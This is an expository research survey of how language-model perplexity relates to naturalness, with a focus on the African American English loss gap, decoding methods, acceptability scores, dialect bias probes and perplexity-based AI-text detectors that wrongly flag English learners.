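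In a text of only 17 tokens, 9.6 nats would come to 0.56 nats per token, but Yang measured the gap on problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, which are usually longer. Mathematical problems in AAE are much rarer than AAE in general, so the relevant share may be smaller than 0.007 per cent. But even a share a thousand times smaller would add only 6.9 nats, bringing the total to about 0.08 nats per token over 200 tokens.

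The bound assumes that each document stays in one variety. It also assumes, much less realistically, that the learner already knows the variety perfectly and only needs to recognise it. A real model has to learn AAE from the AAE in its corpus. At 0.007 per cent, a corpus of a billion documents has 70,000 in AAE. At 200 tokens each, they contain 14 million tokens, fewer than the 38 million words of newspaper text that Jurafsky and Martin used for their simple models.

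A model that has learned a form badly incurs extra loss each time the form appears. If it gives AAE forms a hundredth of their true probability in context, each one adds 4.6 nats, and one such form in every eight tokens is enough to produce a gap of 0.58 nats per token. Too little training data can therefore explain a gap that the rarity of the forms alone cannot.

Variable spelling could also contribute, since it raises the loss of even a perfect model. Training on more AAE would not remove this part of the loss, because it comes from the entropy of AAE itself.

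A third possible cause is how the tokenizer splits words. Yang found that AAE texts needed on average only 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions. When nine models processed the texts one character at a time, their predictions were still more uncertain on the AAE version in 93 per cent of pairs. Extra splitting when the models process a text therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But these models were trained on ordinary tokens, and splitting may have made AAE harder to learn during training. Yang did not train any models, so the study cannot show how much each cause contributed.

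### The most probable text

The most probable text would be a poor guide to what is natural even under a model that matched its population exactly. If a text has 20 places where writers choose independently between a form that 70 per cent use and one that 30 per cent use, the most probable version has the more common form in all 20. Fewer than one writer in a thousand would produce that version. Training with log loss makes the model give the minority form a 30 per cent probability, but a search for the highest likelihood then removes that form from the text.

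Real models behave much worse than this when engineers make them maximise probability. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used several methods to make a large version of GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling also draws at random, but only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95 per cent.

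| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Passages ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Text generated from GPT-2 with beam search had less than one-eighth the perplexity of human writing, meaning that it was far more probable under the model. In one case, beam search continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Such loops have low perplexity because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it is repeated.

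Pure sampling, by contrast, produced text that was less probable than human text, by about 0.6 nats per token. If GPT-2 had matched the people who wrote the web pages, its random samples would have had about the same perplexity as their texts. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens to which GPT-2 gives slightly too much probability. Nucleus sampling excludes these tokens and produces text with a perplexity close to that of the human text.

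The loops are partly a fault in GPT-2, since an accurate model would reflect how rarely people repeat themselves. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) describes a similar error in single predictions. A model's most probable next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the tokens people wrote. But maximising likelihood can produce unusual text even with a perfect model, as the example of the 20 choices showed.

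Holtzman and colleagues also doubt that better models would solve the problem. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation avoid stating the obvious. On this view, human writing has to be somewhat unpredictable because readers want to learn something from it. Holtzman and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not test it in their experiment.

### Typical texts

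Typicality, a concept from information theory, fits ordinary writing better than maximum probability does. A sequence is typical if its average loss per symbol is close to the average for the process that produced it, called the entropy rate. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, explain this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its average loss is 0.51 nats per flip, well below the entropy of 0.67, so it is not typical. A real run of 100 flips almost always has about 60 heads, and as sequences get longer, the probability of getting a typical one approaches 1.

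In their work on the probability-quality paradox, Meister and colleagues propose that people find a text human-like when its total information, or negative log-probability, is close to the model's entropy. They tested this on texts by people and on news summaries and stories that models had written with several methods. Five raters judged each text, scoring the stories for fluency and naturalness. Highly rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples from the model did, while badly rated texts tended to be far too probable. Quality rose with likelihood up to a point, then fell as likelihood increased further.

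This is good evidence against treating the most likely text as the best, though all the texts were in English. The evidence for enforcing typicality word by word is weaker. *Locally Typical Sampling* does this by restricting each choice to words whose information content is close to its expected value under the model at that point. Its stories averaged ratings of 4.13 and 4.15 under two settings, compared with 4.12 for stories by people and 4.09 to 4.13 for the other methods. With standard errors of 0.02, these ratings give little reason to prefer it.

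Typicality also depends on a reference population, because the entropy comes from a model of particular texts. Under a model trained mostly on stories in Standard American English, a story in African American English may have an information content far above the model's entropy, and so fall outside the typical range. The same story could be typical under an accurate model of African American English.

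### Correcting for length and rare words

Linguists usually find out whether a sentence is natural by asking speakers. They call the answer the sentence's acceptability and distinguish it from grammaticality, which concerns the rules of the language and can't be observed directly. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". Speakers find both equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because people seldom mention yaks. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable without being less acceptable.

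No cut-off on raw probability can pick out all the acceptable sentences of a language. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Any cut-off above zero likewise admits only a finite number of sentences, but a language has infinitely many acceptable ones because it has no longest sentence.

Lau and colleagues tried several corrections, including the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein had proposed for another task:

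$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{\log p_m(s)-\log p_u(s)}{|s|}$$

Here $p_m(s)$ is the sentence's probability under the model, $p_u(s)$ is the product of the overall frequencies of its words, and $|s|$ is its length in words. Suppose "cat" is one word in 10,000 overall and one in 200 after "I saw a", while "yak" is one in a million overall and one in 20,000 after those words. The context makes each word 50 times as likely, so "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" get the same SLOR.

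To test the corrections, the researchers took 500 sentences from the British National Corpus and made damaged versions by using Google Translate to translate them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. Crowdworkers rated how natural all 2,500 sentences were. The log-probability from a recurrent neural network had a correlation of 0.32 with the average ratings. Dividing by length raised this to 0.39, and SLOR raised it to 0.53. For comparison, randomly chosen individual ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the others. Likelihood therefore contains a good deal of information about acceptability once researchers correct for length and word frequency.

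The experiment's design also fixed in advance whose English counted as natural. Lau and colleagues assumed that the original sentences, taken from the British National Corpus, were generally fully acceptable, and they rejected workers who did not consistently rate them highly. This was a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it made the corpus the standard. The worse sentences were clumsy machine translations, so the result cannot show how SLOR would rank two good sentences in different dialects.

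SLOR should help with some dialect forms and hurt others. It adjusts for how rare each word is, so "finna" loses less than it would on raw probability. But it doesn't adjust for rare combinations of common words, such as "she be working", which account for much of what distinguishes AAE grammar. If "be" makes up one word in 200 overall but only one in 20,000 after "she", it contributes −4.6 nats to the sum before division by length, and its high overall frequency makes the score worse.

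The word frequencies used to correct for rarity must also come from some body of text, so the corrected score depends on that text as well as on the model's training data. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) used English Wikipedia, because the training data of the models in the study were not public. Words that are rarer in Wikipedia than in a model's training text then get too much credit, and words that are more common in Wikipedia get too little.

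Researchers disagree about how well SLOR works with other models. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR performed poorly with the models it tested. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) instead recommends, for some later models, a score that corrects for length but not word frequency.

### Probability and grammar

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why even good corrections separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so poorly. They treat a sentence's probability as the result of two things, how likely someone is to want to express the message and whether the person expresses it without an error. If errors are rare, with a probability of about ε, then a grammatical sentence *s* and a version *s′* with one error have approximately

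$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(\text{message}),\qquad \log P(s')\approx\log P(\text{message})+\log\varepsilon+\text{constant}$$

Messages vary enormously in probability, so a common message with a grammatical error can easily be more probable than a rare message without one. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people usually talk about a single moon. Probabilities are informative about grammar only when the sentences compared have nearly the same message.

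The researchers tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. They also pooled English sentences without regard to pairs and tried raw probability, SLOR and three other scores. Even the best score ranked a randomly chosen grammatical sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one no more than 75 per cent of the time. Within matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Comparing sentences with matched messages therefore helps modestly, but does not make probability a reliable test of grammar.

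Studies of dialect also use pairs of sentences with the same message, which makes the pairs easy to misread. If someone applied the formula above to "she's usually working" and "she be working", the lower probability of the second would look like the result of an error. But we can't use the probability to tell an error in one variety from a rule of another.

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and they count the choice between equivalent wordings as part of the message. On that assumption, a correct sentence in African American English (AAE) expresses a less common message without error, and its low probability reflects only how often people write that way. Determining whether an improbable sentence is correct AAE or an error requires a description of AAE grammar such as Labov's, which cannot be derived from the probabilities.

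### Languages that nobody could speak

Likelihood might still favour human language if the kinds of language people can learn were also easier for models to learn. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky call a language impossible if it breaks principles that they believe are innate in humans. One example is a language that places a marker by counting words instead of by grammatical structure. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that GPT-2 learned English more easily than several scrambled versions of it.

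In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended this test to nine languages and found no such preference overall. They took Wikipedia text in each language and altered it in six ways, such as reversing every sentence, swapping its first and third tokens, or placing a marker three tokens after each verb. They then trained a fresh GPT-2 on each version and tracked its perplexity on new text from the same version. They compared each altered language with a suitable unaltered one.

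GPT-2's average perplexity was lower for the real language than for the altered version in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance (*p* = 0.892). It was lower for the real language in eight of nine cases when the researchers swapped neighbouring tokens throughout, but in only two of nine when they reversed whole sentences. Perplexity also did not separate the real languages as a group from the altered ones. Russian, Italian and all their altered versions had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other seven languages.

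A model's expected log loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's divergence from the text's true distribution. Reversing every sentence leaves the entropy unchanged, because reversing it again recovers the original. An ideal learner would therefore reach the same loss on English and on backwards English. If a real model does worse on one of them, the difference must come from how that model learns, because log loss doesn't measure whether people could speak the sentences.

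Other experiments on this question disagree. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on natural language, compared with 1.81 on a reversed version and 1.63 on one with an artificial negation rule. Each language had only one training run, so the study cannot show how much the results would vary between runs. By contrast, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that even in Kallini's results, GPT-2 learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their tokenizer and training settings and Kallini's might explain some of the disagreement, and that larger models might behave differently.

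If models had a clear preference for possible languages over impossible ones, likelihood would be a better measure of whether something resembles human language at all. That preference would not help us rank AAE against SAE, because children learn each as a first language.

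## How models score dialect and standard versions of the same text

To find out how trained models rank AAE against SAE, researchers need texts that differ in dialect and in little else. Comparing AAE tweets with newspaper articles would mostly measure the difference between tweets and newspapers. Two collections of tweets may still differ in topic, and a rare topic lowers a text's probability in any dialect, just as "yak" makes a sentence less probable than "cat" does. Researchers therefore take pairs of texts that express the same message in both varieties and score the two versions with the same model. If $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the AAE and SAE versions of message *i*, the average gap over *n* messages is

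$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\text{NLL}(a_i)-\text{NLL}(s_i)\big]$$

A positive gap means that the model predicts the SAE versions better, and raising *e* to the gap gives the typical ratio between the two perplexities. Shared features such as topic largely cancel out, so the gap mostly reflects the difference in dialect and any other changes made by the person or program that wrote the second version.

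Yang used three collections of paired texts. The first has 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning from published SAE benchmarks, paired with rewrites by AAE speakers. The second has AAE tweets that people rewrote in SAE. The third has SAE texts that a program converted, using grammatical rules, into AAE or into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian or Singaporean English.

The method also depends on the two versions meaning the same thing. Yang checked this with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. On a scale where identical lists score 1, the tweets and their SAE versions averaged 0.92 and the rule-based pairs more than 0.98, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, so the pairs are at least about the same thing. But the measure is rough, since SAE texts with about one character in twenty replaced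 at random scored 0.96, higher than the tweet pairs. It would probably not detect the loss of habitual meaning if a rewriter changed "she be working" to "she is working".

### The gap in nine base models

Yang computed the loss on the 1,200 problems under nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The models have between 1 billion and 12 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. All nine had a higher average loss on the AAE versions, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token, with a mean gap of 0.56.

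A second comparison covered all three collections and both base and instruction-trained models. It gives the median ratio of each variety's perplexity to that of SAE.

| Texts | Variety | Perplexity relative to SAE | Pairs in which SAE scored better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | AAE | 1.65 | 96% |
| Tweets | AAE | 2.89 | 92% |
| Rule-based texts | Chicano English | 1.46 | 100% |
| Rule-based texts | Appalachian English | 2.10 | 100% |
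| Rule-based texts | AAE | 3.13 | 100% |
| Rule-based texts | Indian English | 3.99 | 100% |
| Rule-based texts | Singaporean English | 4.92 | 100% |

The ratio for tweets corresponds to a gap of 1.06 nats per token, almost twice the gap on the problems. Tweets are short and informally spelled, so unusual forms probably make up more of the text. A program that applies every rule it can may put more dialect features into a sentence than any speaker would, so the figures for the rule-based texts are weak evidence that real Singaporean English is harder for models to predict than real AAE.

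Memorisation could also lower the loss on the SAE problems. Many come from well-known benchmarks that have been on the web for years, so models trained on web text may have seen their exact wording. The dataset renames the functions in the programming problems to reduce this effect, but it keeps most of the other wording. Memorisation is less likely to explain the results for the tweets, which were originally written in AAE. If the models had memorised either version, it would more likely be the AAE one, yet the SAE versions still scored much better.

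### Counting tokens and reading characters

The Indian and Singaporean English texts had fewer tokens than their SAE versions, while the Appalachian, AAE and Chicano texts had more. This order was the same for every type of tokenizer. Yang points out that the order roughly follows the groups' incomes in the United States, but with so few varieties that could easily be a coincidence. A simpler explanation may be that the rules for Indian and Singaporean English delete more small words, such as articles.

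These texts had fewer tokens but were not easier to predict. Suppose an SAE text averages 3 nats per token. At the measured perplexity ratio of 3.99, its Indian English version would average 4.38 nats, and would need almost a third fewer tokens to have the same total. A tokenizer can therefore encode a variety in few tokens even when the model that uses it predicts that variety badly.

Perplexity per token can be misleading when the texts being compared have very different numbers of tokens. Yang also used Google Translate to put the SAE texts into other languages. For the texts in the rule-based collection, the Khmer translations had about a quarter of the perplexity of the English originals, and the French translations about two thirds. Khmer's perplexity is probably so low because tokenizers split it into many small pieces, most of which are easy to predict from the piece before. It isn't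 evidence that Khmer is more natural than English. AAE versions have only slightly more tokens than their SAE counterparts, so this effect can't change the AAE gap much.

The experiment in which nine instruction-tuned models read one character at a time measured how uncertain they were about the next token and how many problems they solved, not their loss. The difference in accuracy between the dialects grew in five models and shrank in four. A simple classifier could still identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state just before it answered, with at least 86 per cent accuracy. Splitting words badly while reading a problem therefore does not explain why the models solve fewer problems in AAE.

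### Whether AAE is harder to learn from than unrelated text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each text more probable, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. When two texts have similar gradients, learning from one also helps the model predict the other. Yang compared gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, while different SAE problems averaged 0.57. The paper concludes that the dialect version of a text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

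This conclusion is too strong, because the "unrelated" problems share a benchmark, a dialect and the register of multiple-choice exam questions. A recipe or a football report in SAE would probably have been much less similar to them. A more informative baseline would pair the AAE version of one problem with the SAE version of a different problem. If the similarity there were 0.25, a shared message would still add 0.10 across dialects, but if it were 0.35, a shared message would add nothing.

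As controls, the paper compares the gradient of an SAE problem with those of several damaged copies. The results suggest that the measure depends heavily on spelling.

| Text compared with an SAE problem | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem without 15% of its characters | 0.36 |
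| The AAE version of the problem | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Replacing one character in twenty leaves a text's message and dialect unchanged, yet the altered copy's gradient is less similar to the original's than the gradient of a different problem is. This is probably because badly predicted tokens dominate a gradient. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of *p*, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push about ten times as strong as one with a probability of 0.9. Misspellings and dialect forms both add improbable tokens. The low gradient similarity for AAE therefore partly reflects the loss gap, and it adds little independent evidence about how hard AAE is to learn.

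### Surprise and understanding

On average, instruction-tuned models solved 3.09 percentage points fewer problems when the problems were written in African American English (AAE) than when they were in standard English. A separate test covered eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight did worse on AAE, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's score fell from 91.1 to 88.0 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's from 55.9 to 50.2 per cent.

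But perplexity is a poor guide to these failures. Deleting 15 per cent of the characters roughly doubled the perplexity of the problems, a bigger increase than AAE caused, yet the models solved more of these problems than of the AAE versions. None of the misspellings or translations that Yang tried lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points. The models may be better at inferring missing letters than at interpreting grammar that is rare in their training data. Some problems may also have become less clear when rewritten in AAE, for reasons unrelated to dialect. Asking AAE speakers to solve both versions would help to settle this.

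### What models expect after an AAE beginning

A writer who begins a tweet in AAE will probably finish it in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether six instruction-tuned models, with 14 billion to 70 billion weights, predict this. The study used 17,479 AAE tweets of at least ten words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE, then back into AAE as a check on how well the meaning was preserved. The study split the AAE and SAE versions of each tweet into a beginning and an ending, and the models scored each ending after each beginning.

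Each pair gives four combinations, since either beginning can come before either ending. All six models gave the SAE ending a lower perplexity than the AAE ending, even after an AAE beginning. The paper reports exact figures for the two combinations in which the dialects match.

| Model | SAE ending after SAE beginning | AAE ending after AAE beginning | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.5 | 67.7 | 1.47 |
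| Phi-3 Medium | 20.6 | 85.8 | 1.43 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 23.3 | 82.8 | 1.27 |
| Phi-4 | 26.7 | 123.9 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 28.1 | 142.8 | 1.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.3 | 133.4 | 0.86 |

An earlier version of the paper reported Gemma 3 perplexities of 1,354 for the SAE ending and 14,298 for the dialect ending. The SAE ending had the lower perplexity in both versions, but the absolute values evidently depend on details of the calculation.

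The paper concludes that models adapt to an SAE beginning but not to an AAE one. The results were different in its second test, where the researchers showed each model a beginning with both endings and asked which ending followed better.

| Model | Chose the AAE ending after an SAE beginning | Chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 20% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 40% |
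| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 51% | 51% |

Five of the six models chose the AAE ending more often when the beginning was in AAE. The writer's dialect does affect their choices, but in four of the five the effect is too small to make AAE the more frequent choice. The percentages for individual models are not very stable across samples. On a separate sample used to test a remedy called activation steering, Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning only 43 per cent of the time, and Mistral only 30 per cent.

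A little algebra separates a general preference for SAE from a failure to adapt. Let $D_S$ be the log-probability of the SAE ending minus that of the AAE ending when both follow an SAE beginning, and let $D_A$ be the same difference when both follow an AAE beginning. The paper's main bias score is the average of

$$D_S+D_A$$

while the effect of the beginning is $D_S-D_A$. Suppose that $D_S$ is 40 nats and $D_A$ is 20. The bias score is then 60, close to the 60.6 that the paper reports for Phi-4, even though switching to an AAE beginning has moved the model 20 nats towards the AAE ending. If an AAE ending contains a spelling that is hard to predict in any context, that spelling raises $D_S$ and $D_A$ equally. It therefore increases the bias score and leaves the effect of the beginning unchanged. A high score can come from a strong preference for SAE, from unpredictable spelling in the tweets,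 or from both.

### The forms that go with the largest gaps

The researchers also sorted the AAE tweets by grammatical feature, using a list of forms such as "finna", "he be", "she done" and "ain't nobody". Every class of feature had a positive bias score in all six models, and the highest score in each model belonged to a class that includes many cases of negative concord, the use of two or more negative words to express one negation. AAE speakers can say "ain't nobody" where SAE speakers say "nobody is". Similarly, the ordinary way to say that nobody came in Spanish is "no vino nadie", literally "not came nobody".

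*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calls these constructions universal triggers of the bias. This is plausible, since they combine common words in a way that edited English avoids, and the result is the same in six models. But the score adds up log-probabilities over a whole ending, so a form that tends to occur in longer tweets would score higher even if it were no more surprising per word. A tweet with "ain't nobody" is also likely to contain other AAE forms. Comparing the scores of "ain't nobody coming" and "nobody is coming" after the same beginning would show more clearly how much the negation itself contributes.

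### What else the translator changed

In one of the paper's examples, the two versions differ in more than dialect. A tweet about a phone capitalises most of its words, spells "than" as "Then" and says that the phone would "Hang Upp". Gemini's version has standard spelling, ordinary lower case and a comma. Mistral Small 3.1 gave the ending of Gemini's version a higher probability, which the paper describes as correcting the dialect. But the spelling "Upp" is not a feature of AAE, and it would have lowered the probability of an SAE speaker's text too.

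A language model's writing may also be more predictable than a person's, whatever the dialect. In *Voice Under Revision*, perplexity fell by the equivalent of 0.25 nats per token when GPT-5.4 rewrote people's stories. A similar drop for Gemini's translations would explain less than a third of Gemma 3's gap and about a sixth of DeepSeek-R1's. The tweets that Yang scored are a more direct check because people wrote the SAE versions. The gap there was still 1.06 nats, so machine authorship is unlikely to be the main cause. But people also tidy up spelling when they rewrite tweets, so neither set of tweets separates the effect of AAE grammar from that of informal spelling.

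Gemini's translations back into AAE could help separate these causes. Comparing them with Gemini's SAE translations would show the gap between dialects when the same system wrote both texts. Comparing them with the original tweets would show how much probability a text gains when Gemini writes it, though Gemini may also have made the AAE milder.

Three native AAE speakers checked 1,000 of the translations. The paper reports 83 per cent agreement about meaning, which is the share of tweets on which all three gave the same answer, not the share of translations that were faithful. There is some sign that the tone shifted. A sentiment classifier, trained on tweets, labelled 4,440 of the SAE versions positive but only 3,392 of the AAE originals. Either Gemini made some tweets more positive, or the classifier is worse at detecting positive tone in AAE.

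To limit this problem, the researchers asked the six models to label the tweets too, and kept only those whose back-translation sounded natural to the AAE speakers and received the same label as the original. For these tweets, Gemma 3 gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label 84 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so only 53 per cent of the time, so translation errors are unlikely to explain all the inconsistency.

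### Perplexity as a distance

Some researchers use perplexity to compare varieties without treating either as better. They train a model on texts in one variety, compute its perplexity on texts in another, and interpret a high perplexity as a large distance between the two. Researchers have used this method to measure the distances between historical periods of European Portuguese. They don't conclude that people in one century wrote less natural Portuguese than people in another, since a model trained only on the older texts would also assign high perplexity to the newer ones.

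Studies of AAE nearly always measure this distance with models trained on far more SAE than AAE, because those are the models available. A model trained only on AAE tweets would probably have a higher loss on their SAE translations than a model trained on SAE would. The distance from an SAE-trained model to AAE text need not equal the distance from an AAE-trained model to SAE text, since one variety may be less predictable in itself. Comparing the two distances would give some indication of how much of the gap comes from variable spelling. A gap of 0.56 nats, measured only with models trained mostly on SAE, describes how much further the AAE problems are from the models' training text than the SAE problems are, and gives no reason to call the AAE problems less natural.

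### What models associate with the writer

Even a model that predicted AAE perfectly might have learned to associate it with unflattering descriptions of its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues tested for such associations in a 2024 *Nature* paper, using a method they call matched-guise probing. It adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues. Lambert's team recorded bilingual speakers reading a passage in both English and French, and asked listeners in Montreal to judge each speaker's character. The listeners did not know they were hearing the same people twice, so differences in their ratings reflected what they thought of the languages and the groups who spoke them.

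In the version for language models, paired texts take the place of the recordings. The researchers put an AAE text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", do the same with its SAE counterpart, and compare how probable the model makes various trait words as the next word. The prompt does not mention race. For a trait word *w*, the association with AAE is

$$q(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w\mid a_i)}{P(w\mid s_i)}$$

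If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the AAE version and 0.002 after the SAE version, that pair contributes 0.69 nats to the association. The formula uses the probability of the trait word given the text but not the probability of the text itself, so the loss gap and the association can vary independently. Training a model on more AAE should reduce its loss on AAE, but it might strengthen the association if much of the added text mocks AAE speakers.

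Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' associations with African American English (AAE) were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments. When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, the same models produced more positive descriptions. The models were also more likely to assign AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, to convict them and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit descriptions of African Americans milder but left the negative associations with AAE in place.

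In 2025 researchers ran a similar test in German, where dialect is separate from the history of race in America. More than 40 per cent of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. The researchers paired sentences in seven of these dialects, including Alemannic and Bavarian, with standard German, and chose traits that earlier studies had linked to dialect speakers. Every model they tested associated the dialects with more negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions about people.

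The models showed more bias when a prompt stated that someone spoke a German dialect than when it merely contained dialect text, the reverse of the American result. One possible explanation is that developers have trained their models to avoid disparaging Black people when a prompt mentions them, but have given much less attention to bias against groups such as Bavarians.

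## Learners' writing, registers and AI-text detectors

Texts in African American English (AAE) get high perplexities because models predict them badly. Essays by English learners often get unusually low ones. A low perplexity can count for or against the writer. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) follows the method of Cong, who treats a low average negative log-probability as a sign of naturalness and found that this average fell as learners became more proficient. A teacher who uses an AI-text detector may take the same low score as a sign that the learner didn't write the essay.

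### How a detector uses perplexity

The simplest detectors compute a text's perplexity under a language model and label the text as machine-written if the perplexity is below a threshold. This can work because chatbots write by choosing probable tokens. Engineers often strengthen this tendency by lowering a setting called temperature below 1, which makes probable tokens even more probable. When Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, raised the temperature, 86 of 100 machine-written samples that a detector had flagged passed as human.

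Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, compared human and machine texts in Czech. They took texts from the Czech National Corpus, mostly newspaper and magazine articles, and had GPT-4o continue short samples from them. Under a small Llama base model, the human texts had an average loss of 3.30 nats per token and GPT-4o's had 2.14 (perplexities of about 27 and 8.5).

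A threshold of 2.72 nats, halfway between the two averages, would catch about 98 per cent of GPT-4o's texts and wrongly flag about 2 per cent of the human texts (its false positive rate). These figures are estimated from the reported averages and standard deviations, given that the losses roughly follow a normal distribution. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, points out that false accusations are the more serious errors, because it is hard for writers to prove that they wrote something themselves.

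### English learners in 2023

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. The detectors' average false positive rate was 61 per cent on the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent on the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexities than the rest.

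Liang and colleagues suggested that learners know fewer words and constructions, which makes their next word easier to predict. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. This raised perplexity and cut the average false positive rate from 61 to 12 per cent. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, perplexity fell and the detectors now flagged 57 per cent as AI-generated.

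The two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' first language, because exam candidates and schoolchildren answer different questions and are usually of different ages. The rewriting experiment avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same essay, though ChatGPT partly wrote the second versions. The researchers also compared the abstracts of 1,574 accepted papers from a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the main language had lower perplexities, even after the researchers controlled for review scores, but the evidence is modest (*p* = 0.033). Liang and colleagues warned that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

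### Small vocabularies and grammatical errors

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, with 450 essays by learners who had studied the language for at least two years and 450 by native schoolchildren. They also compared 29 essays by proficient learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18, and rescored the English essays from 2023 with the same Llama model.

| Essays | Learners (nats per token) | Native speakers (nats per token) |
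|---|---|---|
| Czech, main comparison | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, advanced writers | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| English, from 2023 | 2.50 | 2.99 |

The English result held when a newer model replaced GPT-2, but in the main Czech comparison the learners' essays were less predictable than the native speakers'. (The small difference between the advanced groups could easily be chance.) A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI writing would therefore tend to wrongly flag learners in English and native speakers in Czech. The Czech and English numbers aren't directly comparable, because the tokenizer splits the two languages differently.

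Al Ali and colleagues explain the reversal by the opposing effects of learners' small vocabulary, which makes a text more predictable, and their grammatical and spelling errors, which make it less so. When a tokenizer splits a correctly spelled word into several pieces, the first piece is often hard to predict, but the later ones are usually easy to predict from it. In a misspelled word the later pieces are improbable too, so a single wrong ending can raise the loss on several tokens. Czech words have many more endings than English words, which gives learners more chances to get one wrong. On this account, errors affect predictability more than vocabulary does in Czech, and less in English.

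The account is plausible, but the researchers inferred the two effects from the averages and a close reading of selected essays, without measuring each effect separately. All the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese forum, whereas the largest group among the learners of Czech spoke Russian and only 16 per cent spoke Chinese. Some of the difference between the languages may therefore be a difference between these groups of learners.

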